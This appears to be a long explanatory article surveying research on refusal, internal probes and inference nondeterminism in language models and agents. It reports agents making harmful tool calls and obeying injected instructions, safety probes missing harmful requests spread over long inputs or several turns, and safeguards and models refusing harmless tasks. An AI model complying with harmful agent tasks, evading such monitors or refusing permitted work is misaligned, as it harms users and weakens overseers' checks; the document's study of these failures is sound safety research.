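The format of the specifications mattered more than their content. Developers usually write them in JSON, a format of nested brackets and labelled fields. Rewriting them as plain text, such as "get_weather(city, unit)" followed by a short explanation, restored between half and four-fifths of the lost AUC. Keeping the JSON but replacing the meaningful words with made-up ones had little effect. Length alone also had little effect, though these inputs were far shorter than those that cause problems in long tasks.

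Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training repeatedly pairs JSON specifications with taking action, so the format itself becomes a cue to act. They did not test this, but if they are right, the format would be a shortcut of the kind Geirhos and colleagues describe.

The change in activations seems to affect behaviour. The researchers measured the average shift that JSON caused for harmful requests and subtracted it while Llama was working as an agent. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. When they doubled the correction, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable.

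### A signal that explains only part of the failure

Gupta and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction from chat and applied it to requests with tools. Scores on this direction were lower with tools in four of their five models. In all five, lower scores predicted unsafe tool calls (AUC 0.76 to 0.86), so the direction found in chat was still useful for predicting behaviour with tools.

Restoring the signal did much less to prevent the failures. Setting each score back to its value in chat eliminated between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, and 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

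The mechanism also differs between models. Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly changed when it had tools, although it often did not refuse requests it had refused in chat. In Llama and Command R, the refusal direction calculated with tools was very different from the one calculated in chat (cosine similarities of 0.21 and 0.39). In the other three models, the similarities were 0.74 to 0.80.

### Checking a request in plain text

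Pan and colleagues used their finding to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, its own model reads the request with plain-text descriptions of the tools and classifies the request as safe or unsafe to carry out. If the request is classified as unsafe, the software blocks the tools and writes the start of a refusal, which the model completes. Otherwise, the agent proceeds with the usual JSON tool specifications.

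SafeKeep was tested on AgentHarm, a set of agent tasks with 176 harmful requests and 176 harmless counterparts. To isolate the effect of the format, the same check was also run with the specifications left in JSON. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | No check | Check with JSON | Check with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
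| Qwen3 8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

Plain text made a very large difference for the small open models. For the two commercial models, most of the gain came from having a check in either format. GPT-5.4 mini refused more harmful requests with JSON than with plain text, but the reported accuracies imply that it handled only 57% of harmless requests correctly with JSON, compared with 87% with plain text.

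SafeKeep also made the agents worse at handling harmless requests. By the same calculation, the share handled correctly fell from 99% to 86% for Llama, from 98% to 94% for Qwen, from 100% to 87% for Gemini and from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.4 mini. Pan and colleagues describe the agents' abilities as largely preserved because overall accuracy rose, but it rose only because the agents refused more harmful requests.

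The safeguard also reduced the average success rate of attacks that hide malicious instructions in text the agent retrieves, from 25.6% to 2.5% across the four models. GPT-5.4 mini resisted all of these attacks even without the safeguard.

### Refusals in very long inputs

In December 2025, researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks and gave them to four models. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on related subjects, or other tasks the model was supposed to ignore, and it came before or after the real task. As the padding of random tokens grew, GPT-4.1 nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell steeply, GPT-5's stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's mostly remained between 10% and 20%.

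More refusals don't necessarily mean more caution. A model that has lost track of its task among 100,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and the AI judge may count that as a refusal. Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless tasks helps to tell confusion from caution. If refusals rise from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 35% on harmless ones, the model has become no better at telling the two apart. In these tests, long padding also more than halved some models' performance on harmless tasks, because long inputs are difficult in general. A model may therefore complete fewer harmful tasks only because it can complete hardly any tasks, which doesn't make it safer in a useful sense.

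An agent can also refuse late, after making some of the tool calls. With longer inputs, a larger share of refusals came late, especially in Grok 4 Fast. If the early steps had involved real private data, those refusals might have come too late to prevent harm.

The comparison between models is rough. The researchers reached the models through commercial services, which may apply their own filters, and they used a different judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5. They tested no Claude models. They chose the easiest version of the tasks, which came with hints. Random tokens and novels are also unlike the code and tool records that fill a real agent's input.

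Models can also become less likely to follow an operator's rules over a long task. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compares prohibitions with rules that require something in the output. Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that each time a model meets a requirement, its reply becomes an example to copy. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example, so compliance depends on the original instructions, which get a shrinking share of attention. Gemma's frustrated replies seem to have reinforced themselves in a similar way to replies that meet a requirement.

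Testing one step of a task can miss failures that develop over many steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six models at a fixed point where the next tool call would be unsafe, then in full runs where another AI model interacts with the agent. Beam, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling 1T complied with none of the harmful requests at the fixed points, but with 14.5%, 23.3% and 37.0% respectively in full runs. GPT-OSS-120B's compliance rose from 0.9% to 47.0%. Length is only one possible cause, because the other AI model could also adapt its requests to the agent's replies.

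### Refusal across languages

The refusal direction transfers well between many languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages and calculated a refusal direction for several of them. The directions were roughly parallel. Strengthening the English direction made models refuse more in the other languages, and weakening it made them refuse less. Directions from German and Thai had similar effects.

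Behaviour varied much more between languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 25% in Japanese and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In English, the activations for the two kinds of request formed distinct groups, but in other languages the groups were closer together, which weakens the signal to refuse.

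However, separation doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers measured it with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are distinct and near 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, but it refused far more reliably in German than in Yoruba.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to three languages with less training data. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. The direction therefore seems to be shared by languages in which the model already refuses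 fairly well.

### Frontier agents in 2026

The software around a model can make it refuse more or less often. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares OpenAI models on their own with the same models inside science agents. Under an automated attack, GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time on its own but only 8% inside an agent called CACTUS, and successful attacks rose from 2% to 60%. GPT-5.2 refused more often inside CACTUS, with refusals rising from 10% to 40% and successful attacks falling from 56% to 36%.

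A model can explicitly refuse less often without causing more harm. When testers sent harmful requests directly to GPT-6 Luna, it refused 46% of them, and attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time. When it ran inside an agent called DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7%, but attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. None of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused a task or asked for confirmation. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe state in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort, probably because more reasoning helped it finish the harmful tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer and found that Claude models refused substantially more often than open models. But agent frameworks, which add planning software around a model, generally went ahead with about 95% or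 more of the tasks, regardless of the model.

Models also act unsafely more often when the only safe option is to stop. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested 20 models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, at 16.9%. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases when there was a safe way to do the task, and in 26.8% to 40.0% when there was none.

A model can again have a low rate of harm because it fails to finish tasks. In *SEAM* (2026), five proprietary models rarely carried out harmful actions on a computer, but three of them completed only 24% to 66% of the matching harmless tasks. Other leading models completed over 90%.

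Developers can improve refusals in agents without a similar change in chat. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests in conversation about as well as Sonnet 4.6, but in its coding agent it refused malicious requests much more reliably and also refused more harmless ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that refusal training in chat transferred only partially to tool use in the open K2-Horizon models.

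A small training experiment had similarly mixed results. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, they then made fewer harmful tool calls and still used tools normally for harmless requests. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its tool use for harmless requests fell to 80.7%.

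## Do internal measurements keep their meaning in a new setting?

An internal measurement made in one setting is useful in another only if the same reading still means the same thing. The refusal direction partly keeps its meaning, since a direction found in chat still helped predict unsafe tool calls. Other measurements carry over less well. Representations tend to move further where models fail, but the distances differ too much between models for a single cut-off to work for all of them. A direction for factuality can reverse during a conversation, and a probe can miss nearly every harmful request in a long input even though the activations still contain the signal.

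### Stable answers with moving representations

Wani and colleagues measured how far representations in vision-language models move even when the models' answers stay the same. They made small changes to an image that should not alter the answer. They shifted the image sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges, shrank it by a tenth, or rotated it by 30 degrees. They also wrote a phrase such as "Answer is B" on the image, always naming an option the model had not chosen.

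The main model, Qwen3-VL 2B, answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For 37.6% of images, at least one change flipped the answer. Sideways shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so accuracy hardly changed.

The researchers measured drift using final-layer activations, both at the last token before the answer and as an average over the answer itself. They took the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original and altered versions and compared it with the average distance between unrelated images. A drift of 100% means the change moved the representation as far as swapping in a random image would. The table shows drift in answers the models wrote in their own words, and how often each change flipped the model's choice among the options.

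| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL 2B drift | Qwen3-VL 2B flips | Gemma 3 4B drift | Gemma 3 4B flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 4% | 6.2% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Padding or cropping | 5% | 6.5% | 11% | 10.2% |
| Shrinking | 5% | 7.9% | 8% | 7.1% |
| Shrinking and padding | 6% | 8.0% | 13% | 11.4% |
| Rotation | 9% | 12.2% | 20% | 17.3% |
| "Answer is B" | 78% | 19.2% | 18% | 20.3% |

Writing text on an image moved Qwen's representation, on average, by most of the distance between unrelated images, yet four in five answers stayed the same. Wani and colleagues do not report drift separately for the unchanged answers, but the changed answers can't easily account for all of the average drift. If the representations behind the unchanged answers had not moved at all, those behind the changed answers would have had to move about four times the distance between unrelated images.

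The 78% needs some discounting because a model can word the same answer differently, which also moves the averaged activation. At the last token before the answer, where wording can't affect the activation, cosine similarity was 0.87 with writing on the image and 0.99 after a sideways shift, so the writing did move the representation. But in Gemma, writing caused no more drift than rotation did.

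Not all drift is a fault. Random letters in the same place flipped only 6.4% of Qwen's answers, and an empty box flipped 4.3%, so the model was responding to what the words meant. A good model should represent that someone has written "Answer is B" on a photograph and still answer the question correctly.

Drift still carries some information about behaviour. In Qwen, the six changes rank in the same order by drift as by flip rate, and in Gemma only the top two swap places. But the amount of drift doesn't reliably indicate how many answers flip. Writing moved Qwen's representation about nine times as far as rotation did but flipped only 1.6 times as many answers. In Gemma, flip rates of 17% to 20% went with a drift of about 20%, while in Qwen a similar flip rate went with a drift of 78%. A developer would have to calibrate the measure separately for each model and kind of change.

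Larger models were not more stable. From the 4-billion-parameter to the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, but the share of images with at least one flipped answer rose from 47% to 67%, and drift also increased.

### Larger changes where code models fail

In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link between internal change and failure in models that process code. They trained five older models on seven tasks, such as finding faults, searching for code that matches a description, and translating between programming languages. The shifts included changes to tokens, such as variable names, and to grammatical structure. For four of the tasks, they created these shifts by rewriting each test program in ways meant to preserve what it does.

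Each task had three scores, and Shi and colleagues called a combination of model, task and shift degraded only if all three fell. This rule is strict about how many scores must fall, since two are not enough, but lenient about how far, since a drop of any size counts. One code-search result qualified as degraded with drops of between 0.02 and 0.31 points.

They then compared the activations for familiar and shifted code, layer by layer. Alignment is the average cosine similarity between matched items, such as a program and its rewritten version. Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations really use. To calculate it, take the spread of the activations along each main direction, turn the spreads into shares pⱼ that add up to one, and compute

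effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

| Measure | Degraded | Not degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.940 | 0.982 |
| Average fall in effective rank on shifted code | 11.85 | 1.27 |
| Share of layer measurements in which effective rank fell | 71% | 51% |
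| Effect size of that fall (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.09 |

Where the models did worse, their representations had moved further from the originals and become concentrated in fewer directions. The link was strongest in code search, where alignment averaged 0.876 and effective rank fell in 95% of the measurements. This makes sense because code search ranks programs by how closely their representations match the request's, so any movement can change the ranking. In classification, the effect size was only 0.20.

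The averages hide large differences between models. RoBERTa's degraded combinations had an average alignment of 0.984, higher than the average for all combinations that were not degraded, while PLBART's degraded combinations averaged 0.829. An alarm set to go off below 0.95 would catch most of PLBART's failures and probably few of RoBERTa's. The 690 measurements in the degraded group also provide less evidence than 690 independent ones would, because they come from the layers of just 60 combinations, and neighbouring layers tend to change together.

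Training on a task may make a representation less stable. In one code-search example, CodeBERT's final-layer alignment when tokens were changed was about 0.975 before training on the task and 0.917 afterwards. In a second example, where performance did not fall, training had little effect on alignment.

A difference between groups also doesn't show which individual programs will cause problems. Restructuring the code lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points on one Python dataset, yet in classification, none of nine standard detectors averaged an AUC above 0.59 at telling restructured programs from familiar ones. Alignment compares familiar code with shifted code, so it can only be calculated once examples from the new setting are available, which makes it more useful for describing a failure than for predicting one.

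Shi and colleagues also tried to use the measurements to repair the model. The standard method, replay, continues training on a mixture of shifted and original examples. When RoBERTa searched Python code with changed tokens, replay raised its search score from 18 to 57 out of 100. The new method scored each class of shifted examples by how difficult its representations looked, and tried many ways of weighting the internal measures. With this method, the search score reached 66, with almost no further loss on the original data.

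Much of that extra gain may not be real. The method put more of the difficult classes into training and more of the easy ones into the test, which would raise the score even if the model were no better. The search also repeatedly used test results to choose its settings. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be overstated. A fair comparison would score both methods on the same examples, none of them used for training or choosing settings.

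### A factuality direction that reverses

Unlike distance, which counts all movement equally, a direction is meant to track one property. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an answer is factual as that property, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers wrote yes/no questions, with "Yes" correct as often as "No". They paired each question with each answer and recorded the model's activation at the answer token, which shows how the model represents even answers it would not have given. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and kept the rest for testing.

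Let φ(q, a) be the regression's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin score adds up the differences:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If later in a conversation "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the direction now marks false answers as factual.

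A very short conversation was enough to cause this reversal. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed.

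The regression may have found a direction that tracks the answer the context calls for, which in ordinary chat is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, still labelling the true answers as factual. The new direction had to separate true from false even when the model was giving reversed answers, and they used it in all the later tests.

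### Facts that hold and facts that flip

The researchers next placed two finished conversations in Gemma's input as though Gemma had taken part in them. One, published earlier, was about whether the model is conscious. A language model wrote the other, in which the assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some religious traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

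| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

People can dispute what counts as factual when the question is whether a model has experiences, so the chakra conversation is the clearer test.

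This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a direction as a lie detector. A developer who tested it with general questions partway through the conversation would have found that it worked, even though it was wrong about the subject being discussed. The direction also does not simply track the model's answers. On opposite day, the retrained direction could separate true from false while the answers were mostly false, but in the chakra conversation it reversed along with the answers. How the direction relates to truth and to the model's behaviour therefore depends on the context.

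The researchers kept the direction fixed, unlike Haller and colleagues, who trained a new probe for each kind of rewording. So Gemma's activations may still have separated true from false along a different direction.

Methods that need no labels fared worse. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that classifies "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question as opposites. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general facts well when no conversation came first. After a long conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on general facts.

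### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals happen because the model is playing a role that the conversation suggests. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one insisting they are conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the margin switched back and forth depending on whose lines the model was processing. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would not reverse with every speaker.

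A change of role can also undo part of the effect. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation, in which the user says it was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95%. This quick, partial recovery resembles movement along the Assistant Axis, where the latest message mattered more than the earlier ones.

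Stories changed the margin much less than conversations did. The margin barely moved when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the reply was one about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model that shared Gemma's name and became conscious moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness. Reading about a strange idea therefore seems to matter less than appearing to have asserted it. A live conversation with Gemma gave similar results to the replayed one, so it does not matter whether the model really wrote the earlier lines.

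The effect was slightly weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. This may not be an advantage of the smaller model, which is also worse at using its context. A model can look stable because earlier context has little influence on it, as the robot policies did when they ignored their instructions.

Steering can be just as unreliable, working after one long conversation but failing after another. A different direction, found at the token before the answer, pushed the model towards "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same push moved the model towards "No" after the chakra conversation, but still towards "Yes" after the consciousness conversation.

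These results come from a few conversations, because each one needs its own questions. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but that model already answered the consciousness questions at about chance level, so there was nothing to reverse on those questions.

### Probes that prefer large features

Sometimes the representation is fine but the probe has learned the wrong part of it. Probe training usually includes a penalty on large weights to prevent fitting noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this penalty favours the features that vary most.

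Suppose a probe classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The feature for background takes the values −5 and 5, and the feature for the bird's shape takes −1 and 1. To reach a score of 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on background or a weight of 1 on shape. The penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, so it is 25 times larger for shape than for background (1 versus 0.04). The probe will therefore rely more on background, even if background predicts the type of bird less reliably.

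Whitening removes this advantage by centring the activations, then rotating and rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. The shape is then no harder to use than the background. The method doesn't require labels identifying the misleading feature, or even knowing that there is one.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. It raised accuracy by 13.5 points on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. It also helped on a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the misleading clue was gender. On a language task where the misleading clue was a negation word, it brought no significant gain, perhaps because negation is not a high-variance feature or because the probe needs it.

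Whitening helps when the misleading feature is the large one. It might not prevent the reversals in Gemma, which came from a change in how the model represented the answers during the conversation. Holstege and colleagues did not test conversations.

### Short signals in long inputs

A probe can also fail on long inputs because of how it combines its readings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes without long examples, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

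A probe of this kind scores every token and has to turn the scores into one number. The simplest design takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens that each score 5. On its own it averages 5. Among 990 tokens that score 0, the average is 50/1,000 = 0.05, while the maximum is still 5. With a cut-off of 1, the average misses the request and the maximum catches it. In a prompt of a million tokens, the average would be 0.00005.

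The results closely match this arithmetic. In the table, "missed" is the share of harmful inputs that the probe failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless inputs that it flagged.

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long | Missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
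| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

On short inputs, the plain average missed fewer requests than the maximum, so a developer with only short tests might have picked the plain average, which fails almost completely on long inputs. The weighted average uses softmax to give more weight to tokens that look relevant, but a million other tokens dilute those weights, as they do in the model's attention heads.

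Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens scores above the cut-off, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. The real probe did much better, but still flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts.

The researchers preferred a design that slides a ten-token window along the text, takes a weighted average of the scores inside each window, and keeps the highest result. With equal weights, a single token that scores 5 among zeros gives a window score of 0.5, while ten such tokens in a row give 5. The design cut missed long requests to 3% and false alarms to about 1%, with no long examples in training.

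Adding long examples to the training set of the weighted-average probe worked about as well, but training took 22 times as much compute. With those examples, the same kind of probe, using activations from the same model, missed 1.3% of long requests instead of 88%. In this case, the activations still contained the necessary information when the input was longer, but the original probe failed to detect it.

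Neither repair helped much with conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. The window design missed 26% of these, and the probe with long training examples missed 29%. The window design also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. A likely reason for the misses is that no ten-token stretch reveals the purpose. The training data also included only 41 harmful multi-turn conversations among 3,175 examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% when prompted to classify the conversations, so the text contained evidence that the probes weren't using.

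The researchers trained 100 versions of each probe design that differed only in their random starting weights, and selected the one that did best on a separate set of short prompts. Another version often did much better on the final tests, but the researchers could not identify it from the short-prompt results.

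## Can heavy demand on a service change how it behaves?

A surge in traffic can change a model's answer even when the user's text and the model's weights stay the same. The number of requests on a server affects the order in which it does arithmetic, which can alter an answer's wording and occasionally its correctness. More serious failures have come from the systems around a model. In 2025, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers caused many more users to receive poor answers from Claude. In December of that year, during a blackout in San Francisco, driverless cars that were able to cross junctions without working traffic lights stopped in the road to wait for remote staff.

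### Why the order of additions matters

To use its chips efficiently, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and applies the model's weights to all of them together. In exact arithmetic, batching wouldn't change the results, because the calculation for one request doesn't use the numbers from another.

Computers, however, store only a limited number of digits. Single precision, or FP32, uses 32 binary digits (bits) per number, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can store are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has no effect, and the order of a sum matters:

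(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Language models commonly run in BF16, a much coarser 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding them one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change it alone.

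A single number in an activation can be the sum of thousands of products. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can work on different requests and complete whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add their subtotals. Batch size therefore affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the main reason services give varying answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most likely token.

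Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the way a chip schedules its parallel tasks. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave bit-for-bit identical results. A server that received the same batch again would normally give the same answers. But users can't see or control which other requests share their batch, so the variation looks random to them.

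### From a rounding error to a different answer

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The model was now continuing two different texts, and the responses split further.

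Rounding can change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. A single rounding step could account for this. The ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 is 1.133, or e^0.125, so the two words' scores before softmax differed by 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. The scores were probably one step apart under the first setting and tied under the second.

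*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the same prompt shares a batch with different questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. The results were similar for all four models tested, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Softmax helps explain the pattern. If rounding raises a token's score by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a developer may be able to estimate how much an answer would vary from the token probabilities in a single run. The developer could then use probabilities recorded under one load to forecast the model's stability under another.

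### Twelve ways to run the same test

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with each model always choosing the most likely token. They tested 12 settings, combining two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP32 and FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16.

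The table shows standard deviations across the 12 settings for some of the results. Accuracy is in percentage points and length is in tokens. AIME is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, AIME | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
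| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, AIME | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 124 | 3 |

If 12 scores have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the best and worst are at least 17 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 17-point gap is only about five problems.

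The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives near-ties more chances to occur. If one token in 10,000 flips, a 500-token answer has a 5% chance of changing somewhere, while a 10,000-token answer has a 63% chance. The reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others, so their answers could vary far more in length.

Most changes in the text did not affect the overall score. In BF16, over 90% of the DeepSeek Qwen model's answers to MATH500 differed somewhere between settings, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Even so, its accuracy in BF16 varied by only about one point. Some right answers may have become wrong while some wrong answers became right, as happens when experimenters reword benchmark questions.

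Heavy demand can change an answer through rounding, but there is no sign in these results that it makes answers steadily worse. The 12 settings differed in their chips as well as their batch sizes, so batch size caused only part of the spread. In a separate comparison, token probabilities varied more with small batches than with large ones.

### The price of identical answers

Running a model in FP32 almost removes the variation, but it takes twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings.

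Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of the additions. For example, its attention calculation always splits 1,000 entries into three groups of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. Ordinary software might use four groups of 250 at one moment and two groups of 500 at another. With the order fixed, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed-order software was slower. A server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 62% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with a further developed version. In one of its tests, ordinary software produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the fixed-order software always produced only one. LMSYS still recommends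 the method mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing a model to give identical answers is a mistake. They distinguish between identical output, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning. The answers about Feynman's birthplace differ in wording but are compatible in meaning. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers should care most about the distribution and the meaning, because a single fixed answer hides the model's other possible answers. For example, a single run will almost always miss a dangerous answer that the model gives 1% of the time.

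This is a good reason not to judge a model by one run, but a weaker objection to fixing the order of additions. LMSYS's software can still pick tokens at random, using a seed that the tester chooses, so a tester can draw 100 different answers and reproduce any of them exactly. Rounding errors are a poor way to explore what a model might do, because they change which token is picked only when tokens are nearly tied. They would almost never reveal an answer that starts with a token of 1% probability when another token has 90%.

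### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

Faults in the software that serves a model can cause far larger changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic says that demand did not cause them and that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, but two of the faults involved the systems for handling many requests.

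In the first, Anthropic's software sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. The answers got worse, and the usual losses from long inputs can't explain this because the inputs were short. The error began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the process of spreading requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

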